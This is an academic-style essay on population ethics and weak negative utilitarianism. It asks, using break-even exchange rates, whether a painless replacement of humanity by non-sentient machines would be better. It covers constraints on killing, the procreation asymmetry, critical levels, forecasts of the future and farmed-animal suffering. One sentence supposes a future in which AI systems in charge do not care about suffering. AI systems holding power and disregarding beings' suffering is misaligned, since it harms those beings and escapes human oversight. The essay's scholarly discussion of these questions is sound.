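Anyone who holds that killing everyone is always wrong has to give up the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but doesn't have to give less weight to suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld have combined a priority on reducing suffering with other values that rule out destroying the world.

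A moral constraint on killing forbids it even when it would have the best results. Some people accept such a constraint in the trolley problem and refuse to kill one person to save five. Similarly, someone can believe that a world of non-sentient machines would be better than the human future but that nobody may kill people to bring it about.

This reason does not depend on how much weight she gives to happiness. Suppose the human future contains 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who needs 3 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering will disagree with someone who needs 1,000 about whether painless replacement would be an improvement. But if both accept an absolute constraint on killing, they agree that nobody may kill humanity to achieve it. Giving happiness weight is not necessary for opposing the killing of humanity, since someone who gives it none can accept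 the constraint. Nor is it sufficient, since a classical utilitarian who rejects the constraint counts happiness in full but must approve of killing everyone in some cases.

The weight given to suffering matters again if the constraint against killing has exceptions. Some people think killing an innocent person is wrong unless it prevents a great enough disaster. The more weight someone gives to suffering, the more likely she is to regard the human future as such a disaster.

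In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) proposes a version of negative utilitarianism that makes consent central. He counts two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and gives happiness no weight. On his view, frustrating the second need is as bad as frustrating the first, so one usually may not kill people against their will, even to minimise suffering. Häyry concludes that humanity could reasonably choose to go extinct if everyone agreed, but that it has no duty to do so. He imagines a "Big Red Button" that would make humanity instantly disappear, and he holds that nobody may push it if people have chosen to go on living.

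The transition that is easiest to justify by consent may therefore have the greater T. Pushing the button would cause no suffering, but it would kill people who want to live. A voluntary decline in births might bring decades of sadness without killing anyone. Forced sterilisation would have the same effect on the population, but it would violate people's autonomy. If replacement happens through a voluntary decline in births, constraints on killing don't forbid it, and the break-even test becomes more important in deciding whether people should choose it.

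Consent also has limits. Häyry describes a decision that everyone shares, but eight billion people are unlikely to all agree to it. Someone who didn't want humanity to end could keep having children, and others could not stop her by force without restricting her autonomy. Häyry doubts that people have a right to have children, since the children cannot agree to the suffering that life will bring them. He leaves the final judgement in such conflicts to a fuller ethical analysis.

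Handfield describes a further reason to prolong the species. The last generations would have their own projects and attachments, and these could give them strong reasons to continue even if, impartially considered, it would be better for the species to end. A utilitarian gives such reasons no special weight because she counts everyone's interests equally. But on other views, people may give their own lives and projects some priority, so they might be permitted to continue even if they were not required to.

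However, constraints don't always favour humanity's continuation. In the very distant future, conditions might become so grim that every new life would be wretched. Handfield suggests that people who had children to carry on their own projects might then be harming innocent people to benefit themselves. If creating a wretched life counts as harming the person who lives it, a constraint against such harm could require humanity to go extinct.

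### Uncertainty about what is right

A weak negative utilitarian might not be sure that outcomes are all that matter. If she thinks there is a serious chance that killing people against their will is gravely wrong, she has a reason to oppose a violent replacement even when her exchange rate is above the break-even rate. The strength of this reason depends on how she weighs the wrong of killing against happiness and suffering, and there is no obvious scale for comparing them.

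The same difficulty arises when people are unsure only about the exchange rate. Suppose the human future contains 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and someone is 80% confident that the correct rate is 30 and 20% confident that it is 3. If a unit of happiness has the same value at both rates, painless replacement is worth 30 − 20 = 10 at a rate of 30 and 3 − 20 = −17 at a rate of 3. The average, weighted by her confidence, is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 17 = 4.6, so she should favour replacement.

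But one could just as well assume that a unit of suffering has the same value on both views. Dividing the first result by 30 and the second by 3 then gives about 0.33 and −5.67. The average is now about −0.87, so she should oppose replacement, although neither her moral views nor her confidence in them has changed. Handfield considers it highly implausible that there is a meaningful quantity for comparing values across moral theories.

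Because replacement is permanent, an uncertain person has a reason to wait that does not depend on such a scale. If humanity continues, people can still change their minds, while non-sentient successors could not restore the lives that ended, even if they could create new people. But someone with a high exchange rate also sees a loss in waiting. At a rate of 30, she regards each year of human life in this example as a loss of 10 units, and she has to weigh that loss against the chance of learning something that changes her verdict.

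## Whether the happiness of people not yet born counts

Most of the happiness that replacement would prevent belongs to people who will exist only if humanity continues. So far, the break-even test has counted their happiness in full. But premise 1 is only that happiness has some positive weight, and someone can accept it and still believe that happiness matters only for people who will exist anyway.

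Suppose non-sentient successors could replace humanity suddenly and painlessly. Otherwise, the people alive now would live another 40 years, with 20 units of happiness a year between them, and humanity would last another 1,000 years after their deaths. In each of those 1,000 years, lives that are good on balance would contain 20 units of net happiness, and lives that are bad on balance 1 unit of net suffering. If everyone's happiness counts, H is 800 + 20,000 = 20,800 and S is 1,000, so the break-even rate is 20.8. If future people's suffering counts but their happiness doesn't, H falls to 800 and the break-even rate to 0.8. Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would then judge replacement better.

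The result depends on how long humanity would last. If it lasted n years beyond the present generation, the break-even rate would be 800/n. Someone with an exchange rate of 1 would favour replacement if n were above 800, and someone with a rate of 3 would favour it if n were above about 267. Gradual replacement weakens the case for continuation further. If births stopped and everyone alive lived as happily as before, H would be zero, and replacement would be better at every exchange rate. Even if being the last generation halved people's happiness, the break-even rate would be 400/1,000 = 0.4.

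### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea behind this calculation in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Broome 2005, *Should We Value Population?*). He had argued for it earlier, in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he examined the inference that if someone would be happy if born, she ought to be born. He pointed out that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, so a couple who stay childless don't deprive anybody of a happy life.

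The procreation asymmetry, which Jeff McMahan named in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), adds to the slogan that creating miserable people is bad. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, notes that philosophers have formulated the asymmetry in terms of reasons, obligations or value. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends a version about reasons, on which people have a strong reason not to create a child whose life would predictably be bad, but the prospect of a good life gives them no reason to create one. The break-even test compares outcomes, so it needs the version about value, on which adding bad lives makes the world worse and adding good lives makes it neither better nor worse.

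Broome finds the same attitude in public policy. Safer roads save people who go on to have children and later descendants. The total wellbeing of these descendants is usually far greater than that of the people saved, but economists who put a value on road safety leave it out. Broome calls neutrality about new people our most common intuition and shares it, although he ends up rejecting it. It may be less common than he thinks, since participants in studies 2a and 2b by Caviola and colleagues rated adding a happy person as an improvement.

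The usual defence of the asymmetry is that someone created with a bad life can complain about what her parents did, whereas nobody exists to complain if they decide against having a child who would have been happy. However, people with good lives can have complaints too. Suppose a couple could give a child a life worth 5 or, by moving to a healthier town, a life worth 10. If they have the child and don't move, she can complain that she could have had 10. If they have no child, nobody can complain. On a theory that counts only complaints, they therefore shouldn't have the child if they won't move, even though her life would be good. Elliott Thornley raises an especially serious version of this problem against two recent theories. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) proves that every theory that explains the asymmetry by the avoidance of harm has some problem of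 this kind.

Another defence compares creating people with making promises. A woman ought to keep the promises she has made, but she has no reason to make more just so that she can keep them. Similarly, she might have reason to make her children happy but no reason to have children just to make them happy. McMahan objects that Gregory Kavka, who used the comparison, also thought there was value in creating extra happy people. If so, the comparison fails, because there is no similar value in making extra promises.

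*A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) defends the asymmetry by holding that there are moral reasons to prevent the bad but none to promote the good. A weak negative utilitarian would have particular trouble with this defence, because she believes happiness is worth promoting, even if less urgently than suffering is worth preventing. If she accepts the asymmetry, she must explain why happiness stops being worth promoting when the person who would enjoy it doesn't exist yet.

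In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks no defence of the asymmetry succeeds. He believes people have about as much reason to settle other planets and create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* grants that few people feel obliged to have children, even children who would be happy, but also concludes that making happy people is good. Much in the debate about why extinction would be bad depends on this dispute. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that McMahan's explanation lacks a crucial step that is closely connected with the asymmetry.

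### When good lives offset bad ones

The calculation that gave a break-even rate of 0.8 is a version of an argument by Nils Holtug. He imagines that people can either continue the human race or let it die out by having no children. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. Holtug argues that if their misery counts against creating them and everyone else's happiness does not count, it would be better to let humanity die out.

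Mogensen replies that this doesn't follow from the asymmetry. Holtug assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always makes a bad thing, and people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this.

If adding a person with a good life is neutral, the world with her must be neither better than the world without her, nor worse, nor equally good. Philosophers call such outcomes incommensurable. Suppose the world contains one person, and we could add another whose life would be worth either 5 or 6. If adding her left the world exactly as good as before in both cases, the two outcomes would be equally good, but the one where her life is worth 6 is clearly better.

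Mogensen then compares three worlds. The names are added here, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| World | Amir | Bea | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | – | – |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Modest adds only good lives to Small, so according to the asymmetry, Small isn't better than Modest. Mixed is better than Modest, because Chen gains 4 and Bea loses only 2. If Small were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Modest, which it isn't. So Small isn't better than Mixed, even though Mixed adds Bea's bad life and Chen's good one, which means that Chen's supposedly neutral life has offset Bea's bad one. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things, and he considers it a reason to give up the idea that adding good lives is neutral.

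Giving suffering extra weight affects one step of the argument. If a weight w applies to lives that are bad on balance, the new lives are worth 2 in Modest and 5 − w in Mixed, so Mixed is better only if w is below 3. The higher w is, the more happiness Mixed must contain to be better.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,000-year example. In a third possible world, everyone alive now dies painlessly today, but all the future people still somehow come into existence, with lives barely worth living. The asymmetry implies that replacement isn't better than this third world. Continuation is better than the third world if 20,800 units of happiness outweigh 1,000 units of suffering, which they do at any exchange rate below about 20.8. So replacement isn't better than continuation at these rates, and the result of 0.8 was a mistake. Above 20.8, Mogensen's argument no longer rules out that replacement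 is better. The break-even rate is the same as when everyone's happiness counts, because future happiness can still cancel future suffering even if it can't make the world better.

However, it doesn't follow that replacement would be a loss. Mogensen points out that adding neutral lives can cancel out good things as well. Suppose one person has a life worth 5. We could raise this to 6 and add someone with a life worth 1, or leave it at 5 and add someone with a life worth 5. Two lives worth 5 are better than lives worth 6 and 1, but by the asymmetry they aren't better than the first person living alone at 5. So lives worth 6 and 1 can't be better than the first person living alone at 5 either, even though the first person gains and the added life is good.

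In the 1,000-year example, imagine again that everyone alive dies painlessly today, but that the future people all have lives so wonderful that this world is better than continuation. Compared with replacement, this world only adds good lives, so it isn't better than replacement. Continuation is worse than this world, so it isn't better than replacement either. So at exchange rates below 20.8, neither continuation nor replacement is better, even though sudden replacement would kill everyone alive and deprive them of 800 units of happiness. Mogensen accepts that people may have other reasons to value humanity's survival, but warns that additional good lives could neutralise these too.

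It is hard to believe that future people's good lives could cancel the harm of killing everyone alive. But even on this view, sudden replacement isn't the best option, because people could instead live out their lives without having children. They would keep their 800 units of happiness and create no bad lives.

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) offers a theory that gives existing people more protection. In a case he calls Mixed Addition, we can leave Adam as the only person or also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. Only Abel would have a complaint, so counting complaints favours creating nobody. Thomas suggests that Eve's and Cain's happiness can justify creating all three without requiring it.

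His theory concerns what people ought to choose, rather than which outcome is better. When one option contains more people than the other, the surplus people count only if their lives are bad overall. In a choice between continuation and replacement, all future humans are surplus. With suffering weighted by w, their lives are worth 20,000 − 1,000w in the example. At w = 3 this total is positive, so it doesn't count, and people ought to reject sudden replacement because those already alive would lose 800 units. At w = 30 the total is −10,000, which outweighs the 800 and favours replacement. The verdict changes at w = 20.8, as it does when everyone's happiness counts.

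But Thomas calls this version of the theory "hard" because creating good lives can't justify any harm to people who would exist anyway. If raising another generation made existing people even slightly worse off on balance, they ought to let humanity end. On a "soft" version, they could choose either. If having children makes them happier, or if being the last generation would make them despair, then on the hard version they ought to continue humanity.

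### Critical levels

Some philosophers think that adding a happy person improves the world only if she is happy enough. On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount, called the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 2, adding a life worth 5 improves the world by 3, while adding a life worth 1 makes the world worse by 1, even though that life is good for the person living it.

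Mogensen notes that a positive critical level works like a weak form of the asymmetry. If the level is 2, a life worth 5 and a life worth −5 contribute 3 and −7, so adding both makes the world worse. One reason to hold such a view is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of excellent lives. Another is to give weight to long lives. At the same critical level, one life worth 10 contributes 8, while two half-length lives worth 5 each contribute 6 in total.

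A critical level can greatly lower the break-even rate. With a neutral point of 2 on the Cantril ladder, the rate for a painless transition was about 57. Suppose all future lives are equally long and each must average more than three steps above neutral to improve the world. Subtracting three steps from everyone is arithmetically the same as moving the neutral point to 5, so the break-even rate falls to about 1.5.

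But this calculation gives extra weight to more than suffering. If the neutral point is 2, a person on step 4 has a good life, but she is one step below the critical level, and the calculation multiplies that shortfall by w as if it were suffering. A weak negative utilitarian could instead multiply only the suffering below the neutral point by w, and subtract the critical level for each person without extra weight. For a hundred people, the future would then be worth 339.1 − 5.9w − 300, which gives a break-even rate of about 6.6.

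| Critical level above a neutral point of 2 | w* if all shortfalls from the critical level get extra weight | w* if only suffering gets extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 57 | 57 |
| 1 step | 17 | 41 |
| 2 steps | 5.0 | 24 |
| 3 steps | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With a critical level four steps above neutral, replacement would be better on either method, even for someone who gives suffering no extra weight.

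The main objection to a positive critical level is that it can favour misery over happiness. Thornley (2022) explains in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that on such views, any population of awful lives is better than some population of good ones. For example, if the critical level is 3, a life worth −97 contributes −100, while 51 lives worth 1 each contribute −102. It would then be better to add one person in terrible suffering than 51 people who are mildly happy. If suffering is given extra weight, it takes more mildly happy people to produce this result, but the problem remains.

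Other philosophers replace the single critical level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, and one population is better than another only if its value is at least as high at every critical level in the range and higher at some. Thornley compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. With a critical level of 0, the populations' values are 5 and 6, so the larger population is better. With a critical level of 4, the values are 1 and −6, so the smaller one is better. If the range includes both critical levels, neither population is better. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, attributes this incomparability to the difficulty of deciding what makes a life valuable and the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare.

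If the critical level could be anywhere from zero to three steps above a neutral point of 2, and all shortfalls get extra weight, continuation is better at exchange rates below 1.5, replacement is better above 57, and there is no verdict in between. If only suffering gets extra weight, the range with no verdict narrows to between 6.6 and 57.

Thornley objects that critical ranges make neutrality too "greedy". He describes "blank" lives, which contain nothing good or bad, such as a life of dreamless sleep. If blank lives fall within the range, adding enough of them to a wonderful population makes it no better than an awful one.

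The successors' world is still worth zero, but only if critical levels apply solely to beings that can be well or badly off. If a machine that feels nothing counted as a person with a welfare of zero, a critical level of 2 would mean that each machine made the world worse by 2. A trillion of them would then be a catastrophe, although nobody would suffer. The natural reply is that a machine without experiences, like a stone, has no welfare at all, which is different from having a welfare of zero.

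### A range of exchange rates

Thornley prefers to put the imprecision in the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. He imagines a child who must eat five Brussels sprouts to get some jelly. The child knows how both taste, but eating both may be neither better nor worse than eating neither. If the two options were exactly equally good, taking away one sprout would make eating both better, but it need not. Thornley concludes that there can be a range of exchange rates, none more correct than the others. One outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good at every rate in the range and better at some.

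As an illustration, Thornley gives happiness a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and suffering the rest, so w lies between about 0.67 and 1.5. A life with 6 units of suffering is then bad if it contains less than 4 units of happiness and good if it contains more than 9. If it contains from 4 to 9, adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. A life with some happiness and no suffering always improves the world, so this view rejects the asymmetry. Blank lives make no difference, so it doesn't matter whether the successors count as having them.

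On this view, continuation is better than replacement if the break-even rate is above the whole range of exchange rates, replacement is better if the rate is below the whole range, and neither is better if it falls inside. Thornley's range includes 1, so it doesn't represent a weak negative view, but a weak negative utilitarian could use a range entirely above 1. The table compares the break-even rates from the ladder with his range and two higher ones.

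| Break-even rate (neutral point) | w from 0.67 to 1.5 | w from 1.5 to 3 | w from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (2) | Continuation better | Continuation better | Continuation better |
| 5.0 (4) | Continuation better | Continuation better | Neither better |
| 1.52 (5) | Continuation better | Neither better | Replacement better |
| 1.04 (5.30) | Neither better | Replacement better | Replacement better |
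| 0.42 (6.05) | Replacement better | Replacement better | Replacement better |

Thornley's figures are not evidence that the right exchange rate is close to 1, because he measures happiness and suffering on separate scales and chooses the units so that equal weights fall within the range. With different units, the range might run from 6.7 to 15, and the break-even rate would rise by the same factor.

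A range also allows someone to neither favour nor oppose replacement. With a single exchange rate, she would have to do one or the other unless the two outcomes were exactly equal. Suppose her range runs from 1.1 to 1,000. She favours replacement only if the break-even rate is below 1.1, which may well be rare, but she regards it as a loss only if the break-even rate is above 1,000, which may be just as rare. A wider range therefore makes it easier to show that she rarely favours replacement, but showing this gives less support to the original conclusion that replacement would make things worse.

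Small improvements in human life may not settle which outcome is better either. In the earlier example with 100 units of happiness, 20 of suffering and 2 of transition suffering, the break-even rate is about 5.6, so neither outcome is better on a range from 2 to 10. Continuation would be better only if happiness rose above 180 units, and replacement only if it fell below 36. In between, she can't choose by comparing the outcomes, so her decision may depend on whether replacement would require killing anyone.

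## Future generations and animals in the count

Over thousands of years, human happiness could rise or fall by far more than this. The break-even rates based on the Cantril ladder relied on the assumption that people would go on living as they did between 2005 and 2011, which becomes less plausible further into the future. They also left out animals, although people cause a great deal of animal suffering to feed themselves.

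### What future people will want

According to Mogensen, Derek Parfit asked in the last book published in his lifetime whether the love and joy in all of future history would outweigh the suffering and despair. His discussion was brief and inconclusive, but he leaned towards yes and thought that our descendants might "make the future very good".

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) reach a similar conclusion by asking what future people will want, since they will probably have the technology to get it. Their wishes for others could match the values we would hold after careful reflection, concern things we would consider neutral, or be the exact opposite of our values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think exact opposition is unlikely, because there are countless things to care about and few people want others to suffer for its own sake.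 Even an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would not be opposed to happy lives. So future people who deliberately use resources to affect how others feel will probably create mostly happiness. The argument assumes only that good futures will contain more happiness on balance than bad ones contain suffering, not that most futures will be good.

Similarly, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people often do good things because they are good, but that most of the harm they cause is a side effect of pursuing something else. He accepts that the worst possible future would be further below zero than the best would be above it. But he thinks people are so much more likely to aim for the best that the future is positive in expectation.

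In a calculation they call "wild guesses", Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. If a unit of resources spent on altruistic aims produces as much happiness as a unit spent on cruel aims produces suffering, and people cause no other suffering, the break-even rate is 40. If people also accidentally caused 9 units of suffering for every 40 units of happiness, total suffering would be 10 units and the rate would fall to 4.

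These side effects would fall mainly on beings with little power, such as digital minds that people create to do work. Such minds might be able to feel, and they could far outnumber their owners. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are moderately hopeful about them too. Even if evolution made pain more intense than pleasure, designers of digital minds would not have to copy this. Owners who care only a little about these minds might also prevent most of their suffering, if doing so did not much reduce the work they get done.

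Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that a future in which humanity settles space would be bad in expectation only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things. They don't say what exchange rate counts as strong, so a weak negative utilitarian with a rate of 3 or 10 can't tell from their conclusion whether her view is one of them.

More recently, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Extinction is worth zero on his scale, so a future at 10% is still better than extinction. But the percentage doesn't determine the break-even rate. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 to a classical utilitarian, and the actual future is worth 100. For a painless transition, the break-even rate is 21 if the actual future contains 105 units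 of happiness and 5 of suffering, but 1.25 if it contains 500 of happiness and 400 of suffering.

MacAskill, who is fairly optimistic about the future, also estimates how much weight suffering should get given uncertainty about which moral view is right. His personal figure, from draft work, is about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, which is higher than the average answers in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues. A weight in this range would commit him to opposing replacement in the version with 5 units of suffering and favouring it in the version with 400.

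### Doubts about the forecasts

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) lists arguments on both sides and is less hopeful. Violence and poverty have declined, but an American survey shows little change in happiness since 1972, apart from a dip during Covid-19. This progress has also mostly benefited humans, who may be a small minority of the beings that exist in the long run. Beings that can suffer may lack the power to protect themselves, as farmed animals do now. People might also create suffering to threaten their rivals, and suffering may be simpler to produce than the things that make a life good.

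Anthis gave each argument a score and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages reflect how much the total depends on the method of combining the scores, not how likely good and bad futures are, and the scores themselves are subjective. Anthis gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness, so a negative total corresponds to a break-even rate below 1. Anyone who accepted a negative total would have to favour a painless replacement even if they gave suffering no extra weight, provided that the replacement ended all the suffering Anthis counts.

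Lukas Gloor, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, writes from the standpoint of people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes. He tentatively thinks that helping humanity survive makes suffering on a cosmic scale more likely, and that the benefits of a more stable and cooperative world don't make up for this, though he says this is hard to assess. His conclusion has less force for someone with an exchange rate of 2, who would also count the happiness that a cosmic civilisation could create.

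*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that MacAskill's discussion of population ethics neglects such trade-offs. It gives the example of a future in which a proportionally small but vast number of beings suffer terribly. If one being in a thousand is miserable in a population of a trillion, there are a billion miserable lives. With a fixed exchange rate, however, only the proportion of miserable lives matters.

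The absolute number does matter if the value of happiness has a ceiling, as it does in Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory. In an essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a view on which a happy civilisation around one star achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. They then imagine a civilisation around 10²² stars that uses one part in 10²² of its resources, equivalent to a whole star system, for bad things. If the view treats good and bad symmetrically and adds them separately, these bad things take away at least half of the maximum. Anyone who gave them more than twice that weight would judge the whole civilisation worse than nothing, although it contained about 10²² times as much happiness as suffering. With a fixed exchange rate, suffering would have to count about 10²² times as much as happiness to justify the same verdict.

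Humanity's survival might also reduce suffering elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about on reflection, and that, if so, future people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving bad conditions. Out of every 100 units of resources used to help or harm, 2.5 would go to creating suffering and an expected 97.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 4.9, to relieving it. On these figures, humanity would prevent more suffering than it creates, so replacing it would be a loss at every exchange rate between happiness and suffering, unless its successors did the same work.

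But this result is fragile. If 10 of the 100 units went to creating suffering, only 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 would go to relieving it. The two amounts are equal when 4.8 units go to creating suffering, which is less than double the original guess. People with good intentions might also increase suffering if they tried to help other beings by creating more of them.

### Why the likeliest future is a poor guide

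Nobody can say which of these forecasts is right, so the break-even rate has to take account of several possible futures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the human future will contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a 10% chance that it will contain 10 of happiness and 200 of suffering. In the likely future, the break-even rate for a painless transition is 100/5 = 20. But the expected totals are

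H = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

S = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5

so the break-even rate is 91/24.5, or about 3.7. The unlikely future accounts for 20 of the 24.5 units of expected suffering.

A weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of 5 would value the likely future at 75 and the unlikely one at −990. The probability-weighted sum is 67.5 − 99 = −31.5, so she would favour replacement. She could consistently do so while believing there was a 90% chance that replacement would destroy something good, just as someone can sensibly buy fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn down.

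| Chance of the bad future | Expected happiness | Expected suffering | Break-even rate (w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% | 99.1 | 6.95 | 14 |
| 5% | 95.5 | 14.75 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 91 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 82 | 44 | 1.9 |
| One in three | 70 | 70 | 1 |

Someone with an exchange rate of 10 would favour replacement if the chance of the bad future were above about 2.5%. The threshold would be about 13% at a rate of 3 and about 24% at a rate of 1.5. People therefore need to agree on the probability of a very bad future about as much as on the weight of suffering.

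Unlikely good futures count in the same way. Adding a 10% chance of a wonderful future, with 1,000 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, would lower the chance of the ordinary good future to 80%. Expected happiness would be 181, expected suffering would still be 24.5, and the break-even rate would double to about 7.4. The optimists' argument relies on this effect, since they expect the wonderful futures to be larger or more likely than the terrible ones.

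The size of each future matters as well as its probability. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all the expected value or disvalue of the future lies in scenarios where humanity or its descendants settle space, because these would contain many more beings. Suppose there is a 99% chance that people stay on Earth, with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a 1% chance that they spread through space and have a million times as much happiness but ten million times as much suffering. The break-even rate is 20 if they stay and 2 if they spread. The combined rate is almost exactly 2, because the scenario where they stay adds so little to the expected totals. Anyone who expects even a small chance of such growth can learn little about the verdict from surveys of people alive today.

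Future people might notice that things were going badly and change course. If they changed course halfway through the bad future in the first example, that future would contain 5 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and the break-even rate would rise from 3.7 to about 6.2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss this possibility for the decision to settle space and expect only a moderate benefit. The worst futures are probably those in which the people or AI systems in charge don't care about suffering, and those in charge would then have no reason to change course. Anthis adds that it is circular to answer pessimists by trusting our descendants to choose well, since pessimists expect them to choose badly.

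Expected totals may also fail to give an answer. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses how an expected value can grow without limit, even if every outcome has finite value, when larger outcomes don't become improbable fast enough. Suppose the future has a one in two chance of containing 2 units of suffering, a one in four chance of 4 units, a one in eight chance of 8 units, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected total, so the total has no limit. If expected happiness has no limit either, the ratio of happiness to suffering is undefined and there is no break-even rate. The paper considers replacing expected value with a risk-sensitive theory but doesn't endorse doing so.

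A weak negative utilitarian could ignore extremely improbable futures, but then the break-even rate might depend on where she set the cut-off. If most of the worst futures were less likely than one in a million and the best ones were not, a cut-off at that probability would favour continuation, but a lower one might not.

### Farmed animals

The premise that human lives are net positive leaves out the suffering of animals used for food. A utilitarian has to count that suffering if replacing humanity would end it, and it probably would, because machines would not eat meat.

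Suppose humanity has 20 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering a year, and let A be the yearly suffering of farmed animals. The break-even rate for a painless transition is 20/(1 + A), so it falls as animal suffering rises, even though human happiness and suffering stay the same. The rate is 20 without the animals, 4 if A is 4, and 1 if A is 19. In the last case, a classical utilitarian would be indifferent between replacement and continuation.

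Brauner and Grosse-Holz, citing estimates by Brian Tomasik, wrote in 2018 that there were three to four times as many farmed land animals alive as people, and about 13 times as many farmed fish. They put the share of farmed animals living on factory farms at 93%. In the example, 1 unit is the yearly suffering of an average person. With 16 farmed animals for each person, A would reach 4 if each animal's suffering exceeded its happiness by 0.25 units, and 19 if the excess were about 1.2 units.

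MacAskill and Moorhouse write that tens of billions of animals live in misery every year. They think the suffering that farming directly causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far, and that the world may therefore be no better than it was centuries ago. This is weaker than the claim that animal suffering outweighs all human happiness, because human wellbeing was presumably above zero before those gains. Bringing the classical balance to zero would require the stronger claim.

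Experts disagree about how many farmed animals have bad lives. *Compassion, by the Pound*, a book by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, rates the welfare of pigs and caged laying hens as negative. It rates the welfare of beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and chickens raised for meat as positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who report these ratings, say that other experts disagree, especially about the meat chickens. These birds get enough food and water, but breeders have made them too heavy for their joints, which may leave them in pain for their last two weeks.

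Whether chickens have more happiness than suffering is disputed, and the answer could by itself determine the verdict on replacement. Suppose the count includes two chickens for each person in the example and no other animals. If each chicken has 1 unit of happiness on balance, replacement would end that happiness too, so the break-even rate would rise to 22/1 = 22. If each has 2 units of suffering on balance, the rate would fall to 20/5 = 4. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 would oppose replacement in the first case and favour it in the second.

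These figures use life-level weighting. With moment-level weighting, if each of the two chickens had 1 unit of happiness and 3 of suffering, the totals would be 22 and 7, and the rate would be about 3.1 instead of 4.

### Comparing a chicken with a person

Most utilitarians hold that a unit of suffering is equally bad whoever feels it, but an animal may feel less than a person does in similar conditions, or nothing at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest weighting animals' welfare by how conscious they are, or by how confident we are that they are conscious. They cite an Open Philanthropy Project estimate that cows are 80% likely to be conscious. A cow that would have 5 units of suffering if conscious therefore has an expected suffering of 4 units, just as an 80% chance of 5 units of future suffering counts as 4.

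One might measure the degree of consciousness by brain mass, mental abilities or the number of neurons, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose the 16 animals for each person would have 5 units of suffering each if they felt as intensely as people do, for a total of 80. If each animal has 1/400 as many neurons as a person, weighting by neurons reduces that total to 0.2.

| How to weight the animals | Weight of each animal | Animal suffering (A) | Break-even rate (w*) |
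|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 1 | 80 | 0.25 |
| By the square root of the neuron count | 1/20 | 4 | 4 |
| By the neuron count | 1/400 | 0.2 | 17 |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz found a similar reversal in a model of a spacefaring civilisation resembling today's. Its expected value was positive when they weighted beings by neuron count, because happy people dominated the total. Using the square root of neuron count made the value negative, because suffering wild animals then dominated. They had little confidence in several other assumptions that could also reverse the result.

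It is hard to see how to choose between the three methods. Neurons do many things besides producing pain, so an animal with few of them might be much less intelligent than a person but suffer almost as intensely. But giving every animal the same weight as a person ignores the possibility that a larger brain allows more intense experience. Animals also can't report how intensely they suffer. If a utilitarian gives each method a one in three chance of being right, the expected animal suffering is about 28 units and the rate is about 0.7. Even a one in ten chance that animals feel as intensely as people contributes 8 units, enough to bring the rate below 2.3.

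### How long farming lasts

Animal suffering counts for less if people will soon stop farming animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is more likely than not that animal farming will decline substantially or end, because people may come to care more about animals and plant-based or lab-grown meat may become cheaper. But they note that meat consumption per person had been growing for more than 50 years, and that some people would refuse lab-grown meat.

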